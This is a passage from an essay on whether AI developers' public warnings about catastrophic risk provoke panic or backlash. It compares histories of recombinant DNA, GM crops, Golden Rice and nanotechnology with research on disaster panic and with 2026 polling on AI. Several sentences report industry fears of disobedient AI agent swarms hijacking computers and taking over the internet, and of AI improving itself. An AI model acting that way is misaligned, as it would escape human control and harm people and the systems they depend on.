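In 1977 Berg wrote to a senator that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". By the following year members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, one of which would have imposed prison sentences for breaking the NIH rules. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the 1974 letter, called the pause "a silly emotional response". Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space elsewhere while they waited for their laboratory, and one of them, Walter Gilbert, went to a British biological warfare centre to clone genes. Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time, describes half a decade of recrimination and anxiety.

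None of this lasted. By early 1978 Berg could point to more than 250 studies that had found no sign of harm to people or the environment. The bills in Congress lost support, and the NIH substantially relaxed its rules at the end of that year and again in 1980. In October 1980 shares in Genentech, a company founded to exploit the technique, doubled in value when they went on sale. Berg learned the same day that he had won the Nobel prize.

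More surprisingly, Scheffler found that companies came to prefer Cambridge because it had rules. When Biogen was looking for its first American laboratory in 1980, a company executive wrote that in Cambridge "the battle […] has been fought", while the surrounding towns were still uncertain. Biogen even negotiated with the city to revive its ordinance, which the council had accidentally repealed.

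Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried to settle in neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules. It told officials that radicals and headline-seeking politicians had created the old fears. Its founder, Mark Ptashne, offered to swallow anything made in the laboratory. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan and were not reassured. One alderman asked how residents were supposed to feel if scientists themselves had been frightened five years earlier. The company gave up on Somerville, had more trouble in Boston and settled in Cambridge in 1982.

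The alderman's question is awkward for supporters of disclosure because the scientists' warning still frightened people after most of the scientists had stopped worrying. Openness was one reason Cambridge became friendlier, but the city had also lost its factories and needed taxes and jobs. Vellucci privately told the Genetics Institute's chief executive that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted the company to come.

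Historians still disagreed at the fiftieth anniversary in 2025. Luis Campos, lead organiser of a commemorative meeting at Asilomar, describes three rival accounts of the 1975 conference in Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. Some people remember responsible self-government, others a needless disruption of science, and others an elite that wanted to escape regulation. Hurlbut (2025) is closest to the third in *Taking responsibility*, arguing that letting scientists govern themselves may win public acquiescence for a while but has ultimately "engendered reactive distrust". Scheffler thinks historians have paid too much attention to Washington. He argues that local rules, which ninety communities around Boston had by 2024, helped to build the industry. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* likewise credits the citizens' board with helping to make Cambridge a biotech capital.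 GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026), which covered a restaging of the hearing by actors, presented the hearing as a founding event of the local industry.

These accounts may give the hearings too much credit, since Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway. But they make it hard to argue that the hearings ruined anything. David Baltimore, one of the organisers in 1975, told Distillations that things "would have been a lot worse" without the warning. Watson thought the opposite, and neither view can be tested.

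### Modified crops and mad cow disease

European shoppers accepted genetically modified food at first. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began to sell purée made from modified tomatoes. The tins were clearly labelled and cheaper than the ordinary kind, and they sold well for more than two years.

In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. Ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, had offered his small daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. That autumn, American companies shipped the first genetically modified soybeans to Europe, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary ones. Officials were again telling people that their food was safe, and this time shoppers could not tell which products contained the new ingredient.

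In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a researcher in Scotland, said on television that genetically modified potatoes had harmed rats. His institute suspended him, and the Royal Society later judged his experiments to be flawed, but supermarkets soon began removing modified ingredients from their own brands. The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. In June 1999 five of its governments declared that they would block approvals until there were rules on labelling and tracing. The World Trade Organization found in 2006 that the moratorium had caused undue delay. By then opposition was well established, and European farmers outside Spain and Portugal still grow hardly any modified crops.

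There is less evidence that experts hid their fears here than in the nuclear case. Most scientists thought the approved crops were as safe as ordinary ones, and later research has supported that view. But some had private doubts. In 1999 a lawsuit made public internal papers from the US Food and Drug Administration, in which several agency scientists had objected in 1992 that genetic engineering might carry different risks from ordinary plant breeding. The agency had stated in its public policy that it knew of no meaningful difference. A court upheld the policy. The papers came out too late to have started the European opposition, but campaigners have quoted them ever since.

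BSE matters more to the argument. Ministers had reassured people about beef partly to protect farmers from a scare, and when they turned out to be wrong, the genetically modified crop industry suffered too. BSE was not the only cause. Many Europeans also disliked large American companies and saw no benefit to themselves in the first crops, which mostly made life easier for farmers. Still, a company that sells AI to hospitals has reason to worry that it will be harmed if a chatbot company's reassurances prove false.

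### Golden Rice

The United States complained that the European moratorium was costing it about $300 million a year in maize exports. Europeans were well fed, so few of them suffered for lack of genetically modified maize, and the more serious accusation concerns children in Asia.

In 2000 the plant scientists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced Golden Rice, a rice they had modified to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. They wanted to help poor children who eat little besides rice. The World Health Organization estimates that lack of vitamin A blinds between 250,000 and 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within twelve months. No country approved Golden Rice for farmers to grow until the Philippines did in 2021.

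The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life over the previous decade because of its delay in approving the rice. They reasoned that the delay made sense only if the government thought the rice carried costs of at least $199 million a year, and they treated this sum as a measure of the opposition's power.

The calculation assumes that the rice was ready and lacked only approval. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who studied its development in the Philippines, disputed this in 2016. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and scientists did not announce a much richer one until 2005. Breeders then had to cross it into varieties that Asian farmers would plant, and one leading candidate had disappointing yields. Activists destroyed a field trial in 2013, but Stone and Glover found little evidence that activists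 had caused the long delay.

The two sides may be explaining different parts of the same decade. If the rice would have needed six of those ten years for breeding anyway, opposition and excessive regulation could account for at most four, or about 560,000 years of life if the losses were spread evenly. That would still be a terrible loss, though the figure would be lower if vitamin A capsules reached some of the same children or if farmers were slow to plant the rice.

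Since 2021, breeding problems have been a weaker explanation for the delay to Golden Rice. In April 2024 a Philippine appeals court revoked the rice's permits after a farmers' group, Greenpeace and others asked it to intervene. The opponents say nobody has shown the rice to be safe enough. If they are wrong, as most scientists in the field believe, this is the best example in the three histories of opposition stopping something that would have helped people in great need.

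### Whether the cases make a rule

Backlashes do happen, and some have cost lives. But the reassurance view also depends on experts' warnings being what sets them off, and there is little evidence of that in these three cases. Only the biologists publicly warned about their own technology before anything had gone wrong, and the opposition they met was the shortest of the three. Lasting opposition to nuclear power and modified food came after officials had withheld bad news or given reassurances that proved false, as one would expect from Berg's warning about waiting too long.

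The cases do not fit the pattern neatly. The AEC was fairly open in publishing WASH-740 in 1957, and critics used the report against it for the next sixteen years. But utilities still ordered dozens of reactors in the mid-1960s, so publication had not stopped the industry. Before the fight in Cambridge, the biologists had been open but Harvard had not, and it is hard to say which of them the residents were reacting to. In Europe, the false reassurance was about beef, and nobody had hidden a known danger in the soybeans.

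Other differences between the technologies could explain as much as candour does. Gene splicing soon gave diabetics human insulin, whereas the first modified crops offered shoppers no benefit they could notice. Nuclear power had Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but recombinant DNA has had no comparable accident. Biogen still got its factory after a technician poured five gallons of modified bacteria down a Cambridge sink in 1982.

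Three cases are also very few. If candour made no difference and each technology had an even chance of meeting lasting opposition, all three would still fit Berg's rule by luck one time in eight. The real chance is higher, because nobody picked these technologies at random and people remember them for the fights over them.

Such a selection leaves out cases like leaded petrol, where the alarm was justified but faded. In 1924 several American workers died after exposure to the lead additive, newspapers took up the story and some cities banned the fuel. The industry insisted that it was safe for the public, and a government committee found no good reason to prohibit it. These reassurances prevented a lasting backlash, so motorists burned leaded petrol for another half-century, and it damaged the brains of children all over the world.

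Besides being candid, the biologists could test their fears gradually, using weakened bacteria in sealed rooms, and after four years they had a good deal of evidence that the work was safe. Someone who warns that a superintelligent machine might escape human control cannot first collect 250 harmless examples, so this fear may not fade in the same way, even if it is mistaken.

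## Whether people panic, and whether knowing more makes them hostile

The case for saying less about AI risk depends partly on the beliefs that frightening news makes ordinary people panic and that they turn against a technology as they learn more about it. The history of nuclear reactors and genetically modified crops is a poor test of either belief, because accidents, prices and trade disputes also influenced people. Sociologists and psychologists have studied both beliefs more directly, though mostly without AI in mind.

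### How people behave in disasters

The Disaster Research Center, now at the University of Delaware, has studied scores of floods, earthquakes and tornadoes. Its co-founder, E. L. Quarantelli, told a fellow sociologist that in nearly 700 field studies he could find only "a very few marginal instances" of anything resembling panic. Clarke (2002) quotes him in *panic*, an article written after the attacks on the World Trade Center.

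In *The Sociology of Panic*, Quarantelli (2001) separates two common meanings of "panic." One is extreme and groundless fear. The other is flight in which people drop even their strongest obligations, as when parents abandon small children to save themselves. Survivors often report terror, but researchers rarely find that kind of flight. People also flee in this way only while they think they might escape, so miners who see no way out after a collapse do not panic.

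In 1977 a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club, a Kentucky nightclub, killed 165 people. About 1,200 people were in the main room when staff told them to leave. Most queued calmly at the two side exits, and all the deaths occurred near those exits. When smoke and flames came in, some people screamed, pushed or climbed over tables, but hardly anyone attacked the people in front. Clarke thinks more of them would have lived if they had felt more urgency sooner.

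Two famous panics existed largely in news reports. In 1938 an American radio play presented a Martian invasion as a news bulletin, and a well-known study of the audience described people fleeing. Quarantelli points out that only 12% of listeners believed the story at all, and that the study took its accounts of people fleeing from newspapers. Decades later a Swedish station broadcast fictitious news of a nuclear accident, and within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic. Researchers who surveyed the audience found that fewer than 10% had believed the programme, fewer than 1% had done anything about it, and none had fled.

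Panic sometimes happens. Clarke mentions uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm during the Second World War, and he admits that nobody has statistics on how rare panic is without a full survey of disasters. Much of the evidence also comes from survivors, who may not volunteer that they trampled someone. Still, *Can We Agree on Panic?* (Aguirre, 2025), a review of the field, again concludes that panic flight rarely occurs in disasters.

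Aguirre counts five uses of the word "panic", and one of them, "moral panic", explains much of the confusion about AI. In a moral panic, part of the population demands that the state protect it from people it considers dangerous. Aguirre says that such episodes are widespread and that the people involved choose means that suit their goals, even when the results are bad for society. When Robert Atkinson accused AI's critics of a "techno-panic", he was describing something much closer to a moral panic than to a stampede. Evidence that moral panics are common therefore doesn't show that a warning would make people act irrationally.

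### Empty shelves

Panic buying looks like a better counterexample. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, people in Chinese cities bought salt that was useless against radiation, and in early 2020 customers in many countries emptied supermarkets of pasta and toilet paper. *Reducing Panic Buying During Crisis Lockdowns* cites a finding that lockdown announcements in 54 countries set off consumer panic that typically lasted seven to ten days.

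Ntontis, Vestergren and colleagues (2022) dispute the label in *Is it really "panic buying"?* They cite evidence that only 3% of shoppers bought excessive amounts of pasta. Many others bought slightly more than usual so that they could make fewer trips, and supply chains with little in reserve could not cope. In a made-up example, a shop's 1,000 customers normally buy one packet each. If 30 hoarders each take five extra, the shop needs 150 more packets, but it needs 300 more if 300 sensible people each take one extra.

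The researchers also interviewed 23 people in Britain. Those who talked about "panic" usually meant bare shelves or their own worry, and they described their shopping as preparation. The sample was small and recruited through personal contacts and social media, and few people will tell an interviewer that they behaved irrationally. But a family that bought a spare packet of pasta before a lockdown did not act against its own interest. The salt buyers did act against theirs, because they believed a rumour that accurate information might have corrected.

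An official who expects a warning to empty the shops may therefore be right, but wrong to think the shoppers are panicking. Empty shops still harm people who cannot afford to stock up early. Bank runs are similar, because each depositor may be sensible to withdraw money once others do. Before computer clocks rolled over to the year 2000, Alan Greenspan, the head of the US central bank, worried that people would rush to take out their savings. The public had heard a great deal about possible computer failures by then, and no run followed.

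In October 2026, AI executives were privately preparing for a cyberattack that would cut off banking or water. A warning of such an attack could make people hoard cash and bottled water. Banks and governments can prepare for that by holding larger reserves, as long as someone tells them what to expect.

### When officials are the ones who panic

In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) proposed that people in power may fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves. They illustrated this partly with their research on the anthrax letters sent to American politicians and journalists in 2001. They called their argument "evocative, not definitive", and Reason's *The Swine Flu Panic That Wasn't* quotes them describing the idea of elite panic as controversial. Their examples cannot show that officials panic more often than other people.

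Clarke's examples show how the fear of panic can do harm. During the accident at Three Mile Island, the power company's representatives failed to tell the public how serious it was because, Clarke reports, they were trying to "ease the level of panic and concern". They also did not fully inform government officials, who might have had to order an evacuation. Clarke also reports that the US Army promised no chemical weapons could escape while it was destroying its stockpile. Some did escape, and many people stopped trusting the Army's assurances. They may not believe the Army if it ever has to tell them to leave their homes.

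The research covers disasters such as fires and floods, which are visible, local and soon over, but not a danger like superintelligence, which nobody has seen and which might arrive in five years or never. Quarantelli's observation about escape suggests that mass flight is unlikely, since people would have nowhere to go. A warning might still make people lose sleep or put off having children, and studies of mass flight do not measure those harms.

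### The backlash that nanotechnologists expected

Nanotechnology allows a fairer test of the fear of backlash, because insiders predicted the public's reaction and pollsters then measured it. In 2002, two years after Bill Joy's essay, Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a thriller in which a swarm of tiny machines escapes from a laboratory and hunts people. The historian Mody writes in *The larger world of nano* (2008) that both works alarmed the field. A 2003 law required American nanotechnology programmes to study the technology's effects on society, in large part to help scientists counter Joy and Crichton.

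Many insiders feared that a film of *Prey* would set off a major backlash, according to *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*. One survey found that people who knew the book had more positive views of nanotechnology than people who did not, though they were somewhat less willing to trust the industry's business leaders. Readers of technological thrillers may have liked technology to begin with, so the survey does not prove that the book improved anyone's opinion of nanotechnology. But if the novel had terrified its readers, their views would probably have been more negative than other people's.

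In *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006), the Dutch philosopher of science Arie Rip called the insiders' anxiety "nanophobia-phobia", the phobia that there is a public phobia. He used "folk theory" to mean a belief that guides the actions of people in a field and is based on some experience but not systematically checked. One such theory was that the public's response to a new technology goes from "wow" to "yuck". The chemist Vicki Colvin told Congress in 2003 that genetic engineering had followed this path and that nanotechnology might be next. Rip replied that genetic engineering had faced critics from the beginning, according to *Nanophobia-phobia?* (2006), a blog post on his article. It did have critics in the 1970s, although European shoppers accepted modified food at first.

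Rip had seen something similar among chemists. In studies he carried out in 1982, members of the public liked chemistry less than chemists did, but they were not very negative about it and clearly less negative than the chemists had expected.

Part of the trouble was a lack of evidence. Toumey (2005) noted in *Narratives for Nanotech* that Americans had barely heard of nanotechnology, so forecasters borrowed stories about earlier inventions. He found that each general lesson he listed from such stories had a plausible opposite. One lesson, for example, is that the press greets new technologies with enthusiasm, and its opposite is that the press turns on them when they disappoint. Forecasters can therefore always find a precedent, whether they expect backlash or applause.

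The existing polls found mild fear. Cobb and Macoubrie (2004) reported a national survey in *Public perceptions about nanotechnology*. Interviewers telephoned 1,536 American adults, according to Multimedia Research's *Nanotechnology and the Public*. Asked to choose what they feared, 31.9% of respondents chose a loss of privacy, 23.8% an arms race, and 18.6% breathing in tiny particles. Three years later, other researchers asked 1,015 members of the public and 363 leading nanoscientists the same questions, and Mody gives the share of each group that expected various harms.

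| Possible harm from nanotechnology | Public | Nanoscientists |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 44% | 30% |
| Loss of American jobs | 38% | 6% |
| Arms race | 33% | 15% |
| New health problems | 20% | 30% |

The public was more worried than the scientists about most of these harms, so the insiders were right to expect public concern, but they misjudged what it was about. Scientists and officials prepared to reassure people about poisonous particles, which the scientists feared more than the public did, and largely neglected jobs and surveillance. An AI company that prepares only for questions about extinction could make the same mistake.

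The scientists were not always better informed than the public. Maria Powell of the University of Wisconsin interviewed nanoscientists, mostly physicists and chemists, about the possible risks. Nearly all had learned what they knew about toxicity from outlets such as CNN and The New York Times, and only one had read any peer-reviewed research on it. Several were still certain that the public, which relied on the same outlets, was being irrational.

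Nerlich (2018), who studied public discussion of nanotechnology from its early years, recalls that the outcry academics had expected never came and that the excitement of 2003 to 2006 gradually faded. Priest observes in *No Objections to Nano?* that nanotechnology has provoked much less concern than biotechnology.

### The same fear in synthetic biology

Synthetic biologists, who redesign living things to make useful products, later repeated the pattern. Marris (2015) spent five years among them and describes "synbiophobia-phobia", the fear that the public will fear synthetic biology, in *The Construction of Imaginaries of the Public as a Threat*. When a British research funding council listed the field's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats in 2009, it identified "public perceptions and fears" as the main threat.

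In 2013, American pollsters asked whether research in synthetic biology should move forward, with more study of its effects, or stop until people understood the risks better. 61% favoured moving forward and 34% favoured a ban. That is a sizeable opposition, but the question offered no middle position, and most people who had just expressed concerns still wanted the research to go on. The pollsters treated this as surprising, but Marris did not, because a person can want a new medicine and also want somebody to check it.

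In 2010, British funders instead brought together 129 members of the public to discuss the research, in three meetings lasting 14 hours in all. The participants asked scientists what the research was for, why they wanted to do it, what they would gain, what else it might do, and how they knew they were right. These questions are about who decides and on what grounds, but Marris found that officials interpreted them as a request for tighter safety rules and for scientists with better motives.

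She had a similar experience when officials planning the future of the field asked her and a colleague to write a chapter called "Acceptability". They persuaded the group to change the subject to responsible research, but somebody then inserted a prominent heading, "Public acceptability", in the final layout. She was a participant with a side in the argument, and her account does not measure how many biologists shared the fear. It does show how the fear can persist despite weak evidence, because officials treated each expression of doubt as a sign of the hostility they already expected.

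### Whether the precautions prevented a backlash

Defenders of the worried insiders can fairly reply that the absence of a backlash doesn't prove precautions were unnecessary, because the precautions may have prevented it. Nanotechnologists feared a repeat of the fight over genetically modified crops, took precautions, and had no such fight. In September 2004 the British think tank Demos warned that companies needed an earlier public debate to avoid that kind of backlash, as Pincock reported in *Avoiding a nanotech backlash*. Citizens' juries, science cafés and museum events followed. Nerlich leaves open whether these efforts helped, writing that the outcry failed to appear "despite of (or because of)" all this activity.

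The precautions reached few people, however. Nerlich notes that general awareness of nanotechnology never rose much, and a jury of twenty citizens can't calm people who haven't heard of it. Safety research might have helped more, by preventing an accident that would have made the news. But the American government exaggerated how much of this research it funded, claiming to have spent $68 million on the health and environmental risks of nanotechnology in 2006. According to an outside inventory that Mody cites, that figure was $55 million too high but also omitted $8 million of relevant spending, so the actual total was about $21 million.

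The technology itself may be a simpler explanation. Self-copying machines did not arrive, and most people encountered nanotechnology in sunscreen and faster electronics. Synthetic biologists also engaged the public early, but Marris thinks this did not prevent a conflict. She argues that they made one more likely by treating the public as an obstacle. No one can rerun the 2000s without the juries and cafés, so they may still have helped.

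Even if the precautions did prevent a backlash against nanotechnology, that does little to support the reassurance view. They consisted largely of telling people about the technology sooner, asking what worried them and paying for research on the dangers, so their success would be evidence for Paul Berg's advice to talk before opinions harden. Nanotechnologists who feared the public did not respond by saying nothing, so their case does not test whether silence works.

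### What people do with more information

Scientists who fear the public often propose to educate it. This proposal rests on what researchers call the deficit model, the idea that people distrust science because they know too little about it. The largest comparison of the evidence gives the model slight support, although Marris calls it discredited. In it, Nick Allum and colleagues (2008) combined 193 nationally representative surveys from 40 countries. After allowing for differences such as age and education, they found a small positive correlation between knowledge of scientific facts and favourable attitudes to science. The correlation varied little between cultures but more between fields of science.

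A small correlation means that knowledge explains little of the variation in people's attitudes. A correlation of 0.1, for example, would explain 1% of it. Surveys of this kind also can't show which comes first, the knowledge or the attitude, because people who already like science probably read more about it. The result counts against both the idea that knowledge generally makes people hostile and the hope that a leaflet will win them over.

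Some researchers expected support for nanotechnology to grow as the public learned about it, because the few people who claimed to know a lot about it were also the most favourable. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008), by Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and colleagues, tested whether learning about nanotechnology increases support for it. The experiment divided 1,862 American adults into two groups. One received only a minimal description, while the other also read a balanced account of possible risks and benefits.

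Among people who had not read the balanced account, values made no real difference. About 61% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, both among those who favoured free enterprise and traditional authority and among those who favoured equality and collective responsibility. Reading the account opened a gap of 63 percentage points, with about 86% of the former and 23% of the latter expecting the benefits to outweigh the risks.

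Information can divide people without changing their average opinion, if it makes half of them more favourable to a technology and the other half less favourable by the same amount. If the second half moves slightly further, a poll will show a small shift against the technology. This may have happened in the American polls on synthetic biology, where respondents became a little more negative after reading a short description of the field with examples of its risks and benefits. Many people who began with no opinion had one after reading the description, which could be a simpler explanation for the shift.

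Longer discussions show more of people's reasoning. For *Researching technoscientific concerns in-the-making* (2010), Macnaghten organised five discussion groups in London and Manchester in 2005. Each group met twice for two hours. Between sessions, the members looked up nanotechnology, talked to friends and kept a journal. They typically knew little or nothing about the field at first, were surprised at how much money was going into it, became enthusiastic about its medical uses, and then grew uneasy. By the end they were pessimistic about anyone's ability to govern the technology for the common good.

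In the first session, one group of women with children at school liked the idea of a new anti-wrinkle cream. After learning that scientists were unsure whether the particles were toxic, a woman called Rochelle said she wouldn't touch it if someone paid her. She asked why companies did not wait until they knew enough, and another woman said she thought there was too much money in it.

Macnaghten chose people who were already active in local or political life, so these groups did not represent the British public, and the material he gave them included the views of sceptics. But Robert Doubleday of the University of Cambridge found much the same in other public meetings. According to Mody, Doubleday concluded that people stayed enthusiastic about the technology's possibilities as they learned more. They worried mostly about whether the institutions in charge would notice hazards and act on them,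 a concern that more facts about toxicity would not have answered.

### Studies of AI

Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel (2025) compared data from 27 countries and ran six further studies, and typically found that people who understood AI less were more receptive to it. In one study, American students with a weaker grasp of AI were more likely to use it for their assignments. The researchers argue that this is because AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works, especially when it does something that appears to need human qualities, such as writing a poem. The pattern was weaker for tasks that did not seem to need those qualities.

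This fits the fear that knowledge cools enthusiasm. Oddly, though, people who knew less wanted to use AI even while they tended to think it less capable and less ethical, and were more afraid of its effect on humanity. Willingness to use a product is therefore a poor guide to what someone thinks of its dangers, and a company that explains its technology could lose some customers without making anyone more frightened. The results are mostly correlations, and they concern knowledge of how AI works rather than warnings about where it might lead.

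Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from harm that AI is already doing, as critics such as Tim van Erven suspect. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, they showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits. Those who saw the catastrophic headlines became more concerned about catastrophe but remained just as worried about problems such as bias and misinformation. Whichever headlines they saw, people were much more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

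That is good evidence against the distraction argument as it applies to ordinary people's views. It cannot rule out distraction in a parliament, where debating superintelligence leaves less time for hiring software. Participants also answered questions right after reading a few headlines. Someone who hears warnings every week for a year might react differently, by growing more afraid or by no longer listening.

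Psychologists have more evidence on frightening messages about other subjects, mainly health. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined the results of experiments with more than 27,000 participants in total and found that such messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, which means that about 61% of people who received a frightening message would score above the average of those who did not, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect. They looked for conditions in which fear backfired and found none.

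The messages worked better when they told people they could do something about the danger. A smoker can quit, but no one can take a similar step to protect themselves from superintelligence. Asking people in a warning to write to their representative gives them something to do, but it also directs their fear into politics. ControlAI intends its warnings to have this political effect, which is the danger that an advocate of reassurance sees in them.

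### Why informed opposition is not panic

The unease in Macnaghten's groups grew over four hours of discussion, with homework in between, so it was not panic. When Rochelle refused to use a cream of unknown toxicity, she gave up only a chance of fewer wrinkles. She might have been wrong about the cream, but she had compared a small benefit with an uncertain harm, much as a regulator would.

Opposition caused by panic should be strongest among people who have just heard alarming news, and should weaken as they learn more and calm down. Opposition that grows with knowledge does the opposite. Concern also rose with knowledge among the AI experts in Severin Field's survey, so treating growing concern as a symptom of panic would imply that the best-read experts are panicking most.

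People can be calm and informed and still be mistaken. Kahan's two kinds of reader drew opposite conclusions from the same account, so at least one kind must have been wrong about whether the benefits outweighed the risks. Both probably trusted the parts that suited their values. An advocate of reassurance could therefore stop predicting panic and make the more serious claim that informed people will oppose AI for bad reasons. But that claim is about citizens choosing badly when they know the facts, not about frightened crowds who need protecting from the facts, and it would apply just as well to taxes or war.

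How long a reaction lasts is a rough way to tell the two apart. The bursts of shopping in 2020 usually ended within ten days. If people demand a halt to AI the day after a warning but lose interest within two weeks, fear probably explains most of the demand. If they still want a halt months later, after hearing the replies to the warning, they have either formed a judgement or joined a side, and withholding information would not correct either.

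## What followed when AI leaders warned the public

Since 2023 the people who build AI have repeatedly told the public that their own technology could end in catastrophe. The public's response can be followed for much longer than in experiments that measure how people feel a few minutes after reading a frightening headline. Supporters of reassurance predicted a backlash that would delay useful technology. Three and a half years of polls, bills, local votes and sales give some idea of how much of this has happened.

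### The warnings

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had hosted the Puerto Rico meeting, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Four weeks later he signed the statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei also signed it, and their companies went on training larger models.

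In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. In January 2026 he published a 38-page essay warning of a "real danger" of damage to civilisation, as Axios reported. By September he wanted the whole industry to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI and he had seen from the Hugging Face break-in what a swarm of disobedient agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

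He proposed that outside inspectors work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then try to reach a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the inspectors.

A week before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published his own. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him and a colleague that they would live to see machines smarter than people. They sat in the office "wondering how to alert people to the significance of this". OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which came out of this research, in September 2024, and the essay appeared two years later. Some time passed between the private conviction and the public account, but Pachocki remembers wanting to raise the alarm, which is hard to reconcile with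 a policy of keeping the public calm.

According to Mowshowitz's *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki also expects AI to start improving itself within a few years, thinks nobody is prepared for it, and says OpenAI will hold back its own models if it must but cannot solve the problem alone. Constantin reported in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026) that OpenAI announced on the same day that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a human employee worked.

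*AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reported that President Trump, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the Chinese authorities had all publicly dismissed the warnings as fearmongering.

### How far the subject spread

Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 counted mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries and found nine times as many as in 2016. Pew Research Center surveys found that 47% of Americans had heard or read a lot about AI in 2025, up from 26% in 2022. Both figures cover AI in general, so they don't separate discussion of extinction from discussion of other topics, such as exam cheating.

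Two studies counted the members of the US Congress who took AGI or catastrophic risk seriously, and both used Anthropic's model Claude to sort through members' statements. In January 2026, *What Washington Says About AGI* identified roughly 20 members who took the prospect of AGI seriously. Claude found no substantial remarks about AI from 151 others, according to a narrated version from LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026). In November, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) counted 42 senators and 120 representatives in the incoming Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously, or 162 of 535 members (30%).

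The two counts used different scales, so they do not show an eightfold rise. A member can worry about an AI-designed virus without believing in AGI, and Amram had checked the House results less carefully than the Senate results. But some of the increase is surely real. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026) reported in September that dozens of lawmakers from both parties were promoting new proposals after years of doing little.

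Politicians who are frightened of AI may want their own country to build it first, rather than stop it as people who forecast a backlash expect. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* and told his colleagues that the film's rogue machines were a form of AGI. He concluded that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI and that the United States could not let that happen (U.S. Congress, 2025). Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that Representative Dusty Johnson suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

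By September 2026, Axios had published *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), which quoted one House Democrat as saying "we should absolutely act, and act with urgency". "Panic" is the wrong word for a legislator who is alarmed by a danger and wants to pass a law about it, because that is part of her job.

### What Americans told pollsters

Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, for the website Our World in Data. He left out polls that anyone can volunteer for, because their samples can be badly skewed. All five surveys found that more Americans view AI negatively than positively. The table gives three of them and a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published in October in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

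| Pollster | Interviews in 2026 | Adults | Question, in brief | Worried answer | Hopeful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 1,397 | Will AI do more harm or good in your daily life? | 55% | 34% |
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | Does growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or excited? | 52% | 9% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 | Is AI developing too fast or too slowly? | 64% | 8% |
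| Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Is AI a bad or good thing for society? | 17% ("extremely bad") | 2% ("extremely good") |

The size of the majority depends on how the question is worded. Pew offered a middle answer, and 37% chose it, which helps explain why so few people said they were excited.

In late September Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser takes this to mean that 73% of Americans believe there is such a risk. That is a fair reading, but the question was about what AI "could potentially" do, and someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand might reasonably be somewhat concerned. Asked which worried them more, 52% of the same people chose humans using AI to do harm and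 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves.

Offered four options for what American companies should do, 47% of respondents wanted them to slow AI development, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems only until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that most Americans wanted slower development rather than none, and that people were hopeful about scientific advances but worried about jobs.

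In a 32-country survey, Ipsos found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes what Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West", the tendency for fear for the future to be greater in wealthy countries with many daily users. People there may have learned from using AI what it can do to their jobs, or they may have more to lose. They also read more of the English-language news in which the warnings appeared, so the comparison cannot show which of these factors matters.

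### Whether the warnings changed minds

Pew first asked Americans in 2021 whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI, and 37% were more concerned. The figure was 38% in December 2022 and 52% in August 2023. It was still 52% in June 2026.

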